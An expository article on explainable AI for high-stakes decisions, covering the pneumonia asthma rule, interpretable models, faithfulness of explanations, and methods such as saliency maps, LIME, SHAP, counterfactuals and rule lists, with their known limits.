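# Explainable AI for life-or-death decisions: whether a model can report its own reasoning and features, and whether that is enough

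## What does it mean for an AI system to explain a decision?

Explainable AI is the field of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. An explanation is an account of why a model gave a particular output, in a form a person can use. Explanations are hard to produce because a training program fits the model to data and no programmer writes out its reasoning, so its designers often cannot say why one patient was rated high-risk and the next low-risk. Hospitals, carmakers and armies use such models where a wrong output can kill. Engineers can apply an explanation method to a finished model from outside, build the model so that people can read it, or, with a language model, ask it to explain its output.

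### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a project across several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Accuracy here means AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, scored 0.77, but the project still chose logistic regression over the network for use with patients.

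The reason came from a different model on the same data. A rule-learning program, less accurate but with output in plain if-then form, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. It turned up one night, according to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, and the team put it to the doctors at the next project meeting. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. After some thought they said that the pattern was probably real all the same: hospitals tend to admit asthmatics with pneumonia at once, sometimes straight to intensive care, and asthmatics watch their own breathing and seek help sooner. Quick, aggressive treatment had pushed their death rate below everybody else's. (The "probably" is in Caruana's later account; the 2015 paper states the cause as fact.)

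So the rule was true of the data, but using it to decide care could have killed patients. Doctors relying on a model that had learned it might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had made their risk look low.

Nobody saw the asthma rule inside the neural network, but the team inferred that it was there because a simpler learner had found it in the same records. They knew several ways to patch the network, such as retraining it without the asthmatics, but decided not to use it because it might have learned other dangerous rules they didn't know about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive care, the network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and no one would have known to check for that.

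Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients with a model whose parts simply add up:

log-odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve, or a heat map where two variables interact, and a person can look at all 56. The sum is a score in log-odds. A score of 0 means an even chance of dying, about −2.2 means a one-in-ten chance, and each extra point multiplies the odds by roughly 2.7. The readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly higher than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a black-box method. Its asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as the old rule had.

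This model is easy to repair. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so an expert can delete one without shifting the predictions overall, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. How far to raise it is a clinical judgement, because the records only show how asthmatics fared with the care hospitals gave them. The same display showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, which the 1990s team had missed. Caruana and colleagues again suspected that early, aggressive care was the reason, and wanted this investigated before anyone edited those terms.

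Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. According to the 2015 paper, removing a variable and retraining the model shifts the curves of correlated variables. The asthma effect could then reappear where it is harder to recognise. He also points out that the unedited model would suit an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get. A test of accuracy on past patients therefore cannot settle whether the asthma term is a mistake, because that depends on how people plan to use the prediction.

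### Why nobody can read a neural network's reasons off its weights

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as a patient's measurements or the brightness of each pixel in a scan, and passes them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as turning negative values into zero. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is called the activation at that layer. It becomes the input to the next layer, and the last layer produces the answer.

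Training starts from random weights. A program compares the network's answers with the known outcomes, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers choose the number of layers and the training procedure, but not the weights. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

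Suppose a pneumonia network has 46 input variables and a first layer of 20 units. In logistic regression, asthma has one weight, and a negative weight expresses the rule that asthma lowers risk. In the network, asthma has 20 weights, one for each unit, some positive and some negative. If a patient's other measurements push a unit's total well below zero, that unit outputs zero and its asthma weight has no effect for that patient, though it may for another. Later layers mix the results again, so no single number in the network gives the effect of asthma.

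Sheh and Monteath (2018) write in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a full listing of a model's weights and activations is in a sense a true account of its decision, but that for all but trivial problems it is neither understandable nor efficient enough to use.

The activations do have some order, though. A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that represents a property of the input. (Statisticians often use the same word for an input variable, such as a column in a data table.) Barez and colleagues describe early studies of text-processing networks in which researchers inspected units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks or brackets, although no one had designed the network to do this. A concept can also be spread over many units, as Geoffrey Hinton discussed in 1986, so inspecting units one at a time will miss a good deal. Researchers have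 since built tools to extract features from networks with billions of weights.

### Black boxes, readable models and explanations after the fact

A black box is a model whose computation people cannot follow, because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model is restricted in form so that a person can follow how it reaches its output, as with the sum of curves for pneumonia. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a black box after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes.

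The definitions of these terms are not fully settled. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls a system interpretable if it can explain itself to a person "in understandable terms". *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, reports that Doshi-Velez and Kim found explainability hard to define formally. Their definition of interpretability requires that a person can understand the explanation, but not that the explanation match what the model computed.

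Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubted that "interpretability" has a single meaning. He separated transparency, which means that a person understands how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which covers whatever else one can learn from the model. He divided transparency into three levels. A model has simulatability if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposability if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmic transparency if one can prove things about its training procedure, for example that it always arrives at the same solution.

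A model can be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. No one can step through a linear formula with thousands of inputs, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Even a single readable weight can mislead. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Calling a model "interpretable" therefore means little without specifying the sense.

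Explanations also differ in how much they cover. The 56 pneumonia curves explain a whole model. The second model that Caruana and colleagues built, which predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000 terms, and no doctor will read them all. For a single patient, however, a program can sort the terms by how much each adds to the risk. One patient in their data had a predicted chance of return of 0.93, and the four largest terms all counted earlier hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, ten in the past six months and four in the past three months. Together, these terms roughly tripled the odds of return. This explanation of one decision is exact, because the model adds these terms to make its prediction. But it doesn't identify causes, so the doctor still has to work out why the patient keeps coming back.

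### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, and plausible if it sounds right to people. Readers can judge directly whether an explanation is plausible, but they usually have no way to judge whether it is faithful.

Lipton gives an example of how a plausible explanation can differ from the real cause of a decision. Krening and colleagues built a system in which one model learned to choose actions that would collect as much reward as possible. A second model took the first one's internal representation of the situation and produced a sentence about strategy. It was trained to reproduce explanations that human players had given. Suppose that humans who jump at a certain point usually write that they are avoiding an enemy, while the first model jumps there because of an accident of timing that led to reward in training. The sentence will still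 mention the enemy, because the second model was scored only on how closely its output resembled what a person would say, regardless of why the first model jumped.

The asthma rule, by contrast, was faithful to the rule-based model but sounded absurd, which led the team to consult the doctors. A method tuned to produce explanations that physicians found sensible would have tended to leave asthma out. This is a serious problem for any approach that grades explanations by asking users whether they like them. Lipton warns that designers who optimise for such approval may, deliberately or not, produce misleading explanations.

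Checking an explanation against the model's behaviour gives only limited evidence that the explanation is right. Sheh and Monteath observe that infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, and possibly infinitely many fit any finite set of decisions, while only one matches the underlying process. An explanation that isn't drawn from that process may agree with every case tested and fail on the next.

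### Four people with different questions

How much a lack of faithfulness matters depends on who the explanation is for. Engineers want to find and fix faults, so they need explanations that are faithful and cover a large part of the model. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military robot whose vision system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. An image showing which pixels mattered would help, but the engineers would also want to know what in the training caused the mistake, since that may show where else the robot will make it.

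An operator, such as a doctor on an admissions desk, a driver or a soldier at a console, has one case to deal with and perhaps very little time. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing from the US defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2017) listed questions such a user would like answered, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?". These questions are about whether to rely on the system, and a long, true account of its computation could leave them unanswered. Sheh and Monteath suggest that an everyday service robot may do better to offer an explanation the user will accept than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour. That seems tolerable when a robot has taken the long way round a building, but it would be reckless on an admissions desk.

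The person affected by a decision wants to be able to contest it. Lipton argues that an explanation must therefore make claims that could turn out to be false, and must come with a way to change the decision if they do. A patient's doctor can quickly challenge an explanation like "You scored as low-risk partly because you have asthma", but not one as vague as "Your overall clinical profile was favourable".

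After harm has occurred, an accident investigator needs the real reason for one past output. A merely plausible explanation is worse than none because it may end the inquiry. Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution in such settings about using any technique that cannot readily produce an explanation from the decision process itself. They add that investigators may be the easiest audience in another respect, because they are highly motivated to work through a difficult explanation.

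### From MYCIN to models that answer questions

Programs could explain their decisions before the black-box problem arose. MYCIN, a research prototype of the early 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood by applying rules that people had written by hand, and it could show a user which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Making this trace faithful took almost no extra work, since it showed the rules the program had run. It did not convey the strategy behind the rules, and a later system, GUIDON, added rules for teaching it. By the 1990s, researchers were trying to extract rules from trained neural networks, even though no one had written rules into them.

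The field got its present name and much of its money from DARPA. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) presented the plan to prospective contractors in August 2016, and the programme ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* (Clancey). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes its aim as creating systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. Some teams built more interpretable models, some altered deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, and some probed a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. A chart labelled "notional" underlay the programme. It plotted accuracy against explainability and showed deep learning as highly accurate but hard to explain. The pneumonia results do not fit the chart, because the readable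 model scored as well as any other.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 set of slides by programme manager Turek, summarises user studies with about 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong. The slides give no effect sizes, and the finding about preference is weak evidence of benefit because it is easy to like a plausible story. A study with radiologists is more informative. After seeing example images that a program had picked to illustrate how an algorithm detects collapsed lungs, they could predict the algorithm's verdict better than they could predict the condition itself. They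 had learned something about how the algorithm behaves, which is different from learning to diagnose.

The contractors Druce, Niehaus and colleagues were blunter in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021). They reported that people form wildly wrong pictures of how an AI works and hold on to them, and that many agents with impressive scores were too brittle to explain. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that most explainable-AI systems still fail to help users make sense of what they see. It attributes this to too much emphasis on post-hoc explanation and too little on checking outputs in practice or building interpretable models.

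Users can now ask a language model "why?" and get a fluent answer. Many models also write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. Researchers test models' self-reports, which are statements a model makes about its own internal state, features or reasons. Barez and colleagues list "models interpreting themselves" as one of six current orientations in interpretability research, with its own procedures for validating what the models report.

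MYCIN's trace recorded the steps it had run, whereas a language model's answer to "why?" is a new output. The model has learned from human writing what a good reason sounds like, which makes it similar to the game-playing system with its borrowed sentences. It has the advantage that the same network makes the decision and explains it. Sheh and Monteath, writing about earlier networks that learned to explain as part of their training, saw no guarantee that explanation and decision came from the same operation, but thought both might draw on the same intermediate representations, which would partially ground the explanation. A doctor who reads that a model recommended admission because of the patient's asthma cannot tell from the sentence alone whether asthma played any part in the computation.

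## How do explanation methods show which inputs drove a decision?

One way to check whether asthma affected a patient's predicted risk is to change the asthma entry in the record and run the model again. Most post-hoc methods extend this idea by comparing the output for the real input with the outputs for altered ones. Many produce an input attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The parts may be columns in a patient record, words in a letter or pixels in a scan.

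### Saliency maps

Suppose a network gives a chest scan a score for "collapsed lung". A program can compute how fast that score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This rate is the pixel's gradient, and the program can compute the gradients for all pixels in one pass by working backwards through the network's layers. A saliency map shows these gradients as a picture, with bright spots where the score is most sensitive.

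A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. If the evidence for a collapsed lung is overwhelming, the model's output may have levelled off, and the gradient can then be close to zero at the very pixels that show the collapse. Integrated gradients is designed to avoid this. It starts from a baseline image, often completely black, and moves to the real scan in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change to give the pixel a score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the scan and the baseline.

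Other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network, and Grad-CAM takes gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. For a photograph it works as follows:

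1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, grey out a random selection of patches in each, and run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, larger the closer it is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, and allow only a few patches (ten, say) to count.

The formula g is the one that minimises the weighted error

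Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the black box, z an altered copy, z′ the list of ones and zeros recording which patches are visible, and π(z) the copy's weight. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights in g. For text, the program removes words instead of greying out patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models that rated product reviews using at most ten words each, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but people mostly want it for complex ones, where nobody knows the correct explanation. The paper also describes cases where the method must fail. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of image patches can explain the label. If the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear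 formula will fit it, though a program can at least measure how badly the formula fits and show the user.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME could expose it. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal.

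The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they trusted the classifier to work in the real world. Twelve mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue, though all the students also speculated about other patterns. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which for the misclassified husky consisted of patches of snow. When asked again, only three students trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow as a possible cue.

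This shows that people with some training can recognise an obvious planted flaw when a picture highlights it. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without the explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look. The experiment also did not test whether a strange-looking explanation would make people distrust a good classifier.

*LIMEtree* (2020) points out that LIME hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, so a hidden patch of snow becomes off-white and still looks like snow. Filling the patches with black changes the explanation. In the wolf experiment, the 60 extra photographs give separate evidence that snow mattered, but an engineer who has only the explanation cannot tell how much of it is due to the choice of colour.

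### Shapley values

Suppose a triage model scores how urgently a patient needs care. The score is 10 if the model is given neither the patient's oxygen level nor their temperature, 30 if it is given only the low oxygen level, 20 if it is given only the fever, and 60 if it is given both. How much of the rise from 10 to 60 should we attribute to each finding?

The answer depends on which finding comes first. If low oxygen comes first it adds 20 points, and fever then adds 30. If fever comes first it adds 10, and low oxygen then adds 40. The Shapley value, which comes from the mathematics of sharing a payoff among cooperating players, is the average over all orders. Low oxygen gets (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 and fever gets (30 + 10) / 2 = 20, which together make up the rise of 50. For n inputs the general formula is

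φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, an explanation method based on Shapley values. They justify it with a uniqueness theorem, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates carefully. The theorem shows that only Shapley values satisfy three properties together: the scores add up to the output (local accuracy), a missing input scores zero (missingness), and an input's score does not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes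 more (consistency). The theorem does not show that these are the properties a doctor needs.

The triage example shows how one can misread a Shapley value. Low oxygen has a value of 30, but hiding it lowers the model's score by 40, from 60 to 20, and revealing it alone raises the score by only 20. No single change to the input changes the score by 30. The two findings together add 20 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits those 20 points equally between them.

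SHAP also needs a way to treat an input as unknown, because most models cannot run with a blank. The usual solution is to fill the gap with values from other patients and average the outputs. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) defines the average so that the filled-in values fit the known ones, while the version in the common software draws them without regard to the rest of the record. The 2018 definition gives more realistic records, but it can also give a large score to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one the model does use. The 46 input variables of the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets S, which is too many to compute, so programs compute only a sample.

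### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this method to help people affected by automated decisions understand them, contest them or get a different result next time. A program searches for the input closest to the person's record that would change the model's decision. The designer has to define "closest" because there is no natural way to compare a difference of one year in age with a difference of a thousand dollars in income.

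In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. The advice is correct if her balance is exactly $14,000 and nothing else in her record changes. But saving the money will probably take her two years, and by then she will be 34 and may have $15,000 in the account. She will assume that the extra savings can't hurt and that being two years older makes no difference. Either assumption can be false with some models, such as a random forest with a jagged boundary between approval and refusal.

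### Testing whether a map depends on the network

A map that explains a network's decisions should change if someone replaces the trained weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on several networks, including Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps with the originals after each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

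Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when weights were randomized, as they should. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same map no matter how many weights were random. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph stayed visible for many stages. Someone looking at the map would conclude that the network had used the bird to make its decision. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a simple image filter with no training, produces very similar pictures.

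A map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized cannot help anyone debug those weights, and one that stays the same when the diagnoses attached to CT scans are shuffled cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them, because a change in the map shows only that it depends on the weights in some way. Even the gradient map of a random linear model, which is white noise, depends on the weights.

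Later work narrowed the result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. On images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the check and highlighted the right object. The failures on ordinary photographs therefore show that guided backpropagation can ignore what a network has learned, but not that it always does.

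### What an attribution score cannot settle

Engineers usually want to know what the model would do if an input were different, such as whether a higher value would raise the predicted risk, or whether the output depends at all on the watermark in the corner of a chest X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that engineers cannot in general answer such questions with SHAP or integrated gradients.

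The proof uses two properties that both methods have. Completeness means the scores add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. Linearity means if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from temperature alone. Both predict 0.4 for a patient at 39°C and average 0.2 over all patients. By completeness, temperature gets a score of +0.2 in both models, which is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average. But above 39°C, the predicted risk keeps rising in one model and falls in the other, where it has already peaked. The score therefore doesn't show whether a higher temperature would raise or lower the patient's predicted risk.

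Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to many inputs. For any behaviour near the patient and any score, a flexible enough class of models contains a model that has both. The class only needs to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which ordinary neural networks can represent. If someone uses the score to decide whether a model is of type A (risk rises with this input) or type B (risk falls), their worst-case chances of being right about each type add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss.

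A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that the methods work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small networks on five data tables and three image collections. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. The image result deserves less weight because the experiments treated each pixel as a separate input, and few users will ask about a single pixel.

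The theorem rules out using a SHAP or integrated-gradients score, without other knowledge of the model, to infer what would happen if the input changed. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to show that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem does not apply to linear models, where these methods work, or to the plain gradient, which reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change.

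*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while scores for groups can. The triage score poses a similar difficulty because its 20-point bonus applies only when a patient has both low oxygen and fever.

### When two methods disagree about the same patient

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards refusal and another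 showed it counting against refusal.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. It had only seven input variables, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches similarly (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels in almost uncorrelated orders (0.001). In a follow-up study, 86% of the answers about how to settle a disagreement either gave a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or said the person didn't know.

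The methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. For example, if a model adds 2 points per degree of fever and 1 point per year of age, and a patient is one degree and 30 years above the baseline, the gradient ranks temperature first, 2 to 1, while integrated gradients ranks age first, 30 to 2. Both results are exact. The study does rule out treating the methods as interchangeable ways of finding "the important inputs" and choosing whichever result looks right.

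*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adjusts a network's training so that different explanation methods agree more. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation. Even when two methods agree, both can be misleading about which inputs drove the decision.

### Narrower questions and explanation cards

Attribution can still be useful for a narrow question that the user states in advance, even if most of these criticisms hold. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online discussion posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On newly collected web pages, the classifier was 57% accurate, while a version trained on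 cleaned data was 69% accurate despite scoring lower on the held-out posts. Most of the crowd workers who saw explanations from both versions picked the better one. The question here was only whether the model relied on words unrelated to religion. A list of suspicious words is enough to start that inquiry, and an engineer can test the suspicion by deleting the words and rerunning the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend making the question precise, after which one can often answer it directly by running the model many times. They calculate that about 20,000 runs testing for a ten-pixel watermark would catch over 90% of the models that respond to it, with no false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too abruptly. That is manageable for one watermark, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The test also helps only someone who has already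 thought of the watermark.

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also supply a card stating which conclusions it supports. They made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. In their example, the tree refuses an applicant a loan, and the counterfactual advice is to save 100 marks. According to the card, the advice holds for any savings above 100 marks as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other credits don't affect the advice, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual carries reliable information about the model if and only if it has such a region of stability.

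Their second card is for a doctor using a model of heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age, and patients of 53 have values around zero. In one of their examples, raising only the patient's age lowered the predicted risk, although the SHAP values suggest that it would rise. This happened because the SHAP values of the other inputs can also change with age. To prepare the card, a program takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each and plots the range of changes in the prediction around the SHAP values. If the range is narrow, the doctor can infer from the SHAP values how the prediction would change with age. If it is wide, the card warns against doing so.

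The range is zero when the model is a plain sum of one-input curves, since each SHAP value is then exactly the height of the matching curve. SHAP is therefore most trustworthy for models that people could read without it. For other models, the cards move the job of spotting a useless explanation from the doctor to the supplier, who can run the model as often as necessary, but they don't improve the explanations themselves. Trials with users are needed to find out whether doctors make better decisions with a card in front of them.

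### Explanations that come with a proof

LIME and SHAP both work from samples, so neither can rule out that the model behaves unexpectedly on inputs between the ones they tried. Logic-based methods can rule this out. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as a condition that guarantees the output. If a patient's values satisfy the condition, the network will always put the patient in the stated class.

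To find such a condition, a program writes the network as a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. It adds the patient's exact values and the claim that the network does *not* put this patient in the low-risk class. If the network rates the patient low-risk, these constraints contradict each other, and a solver can prove it. The program then uses Craig interpolation, a technique from logic, to extract from the proof a more general condition that can replace the patient's exact values and still produce the contradiction. Every patient who meets that condition therefore gets the same rating. Earlier methods of this kind gave each input its own fixed range, but these conditions can also express relationships between inputs, such as a cholesterol limit that depends on age.

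For a heart-attack model with 13 inputs and one layer of 50 units, the program took about 0.04 seconds per patient to produce conditions with around 51 inequalities, which is a lot to read. Removing every unnecessary inequality left about four but took 17 seconds. One setting of the program returned conditions that covered only the original patient, so the guarantee was true but useless.

This heart-attack network has fewer than a thousand weights. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with 784 pixels as inputs and 200 units, the first step took about ten seconds per image and gave at least 209 inequalities. The full simplification did not finish within the two-hour limit, and it also failed on an obesity model with 15 inputs and 40 units. Networks that read medical scans are far larger than any of these. The proof also covers only how the network behaves. It could correctly establish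 a condition under which the pneumonia network rates every asthmatic as low-risk, but a doctor would still have to recognize that the rating is dangerous.

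## Should decisions about lives be made only with models that people can read?

SHAP scores are most reliable for models that a doctor could have read without them, which raises the question of why hospitals should use any other kind. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for preferring readable models in decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. She holds that an explanation generated afterwards cannot match a black-box model on every input, that users cannot know which explanations are wrong, and that even a correct explanation may leave out what matters. She adds that a readable model is usually about as accurate as a black box on structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns.

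### Why an explanation cannot replace the model

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that copies the black box's outputs. If the copy matched the black box in every case, people could use the copy and wouldn't need the black box. So any copy that people keep alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere.

This argument is sound for explanations that copy the whole model, but some explanations describe only part of it. The conditions that Labbaf and colleagues proved for small networks hold for every patient who meets them, but none of them could replace the network. A counterfactual can also be exactly true of one person's record. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change to the record may not be the easiest one for the person to make. For example, a loan applicant may find it easier to save money than to get a better-paid job, but the lender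 doesn't know which is easier for that applicant.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how well a black-box model's outputs can be predicted from its explanations. For each input, they averaged the SHAP scores of people with similar values to get a curve, then added the curves together to predict the model's output for new cases. Across 13 real datasets, these predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the model's outputs. With LIME the figure was 54%, or 76% after rescaling the curves, so much of LIME's error was in the size of the effects. The test puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because averaging discards any information the scores held about one patient's particular combination of findings.

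Rudin next points out that explanations that are right 90% of the time are wrong the other 10%. If users can't tell which ones are wrong, she argues, they can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black-box model either. She is convincing about the explanations but less so about the model, because a hospital may have other reasons to trust it, such as its results in a trial.

A copy that agrees with a model 90% of the time can still misrepresent how the model works, because it can reproduce the outputs from different inputs. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the American data Rudin has studied. A copy that uses race could predict their outputs fairly well and produce the explanation "predicted to be arrested because he is Black", even though the original never used race.

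Her example of an incomplete explanation is a pair of saliency maps for a photograph of a husky. The map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture the network uses, but not how it uses it. Researchers tend to print only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. The location may be enough for an engineer who suspects that a network relies on a mark in the corner of a scan, but not for a doctor who wants to know why the network classified a shadow as cancer.

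### Four kinds of readable model

A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that learned this list for predicting whether a defendant will be charged with a new crime within two years:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
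2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.005, an extra rule is kept only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the cases. Older programs add one condition at a time and can end up with 200 conditions when five would work as well. CORELS searches over whole lists of rules. It drops the beginning of a list as soon as it can prove that no way of completing it would beat the best list found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no better list can be built from the candidate rules.

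A scoring system adds up small whole numbers. Doctors already use hundreds of these systems, mostly designed by hand. Rudin gives an example that the program RiskSLIM learned for predicting arrest within three years of release. Among other items, it adds a point for being 18 to 24 and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a predicted risk of 11.9%, and a 22-year-old with none scores 1, which means 50%. Finding the best whole-number points is computationally hard, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to do it by hand.

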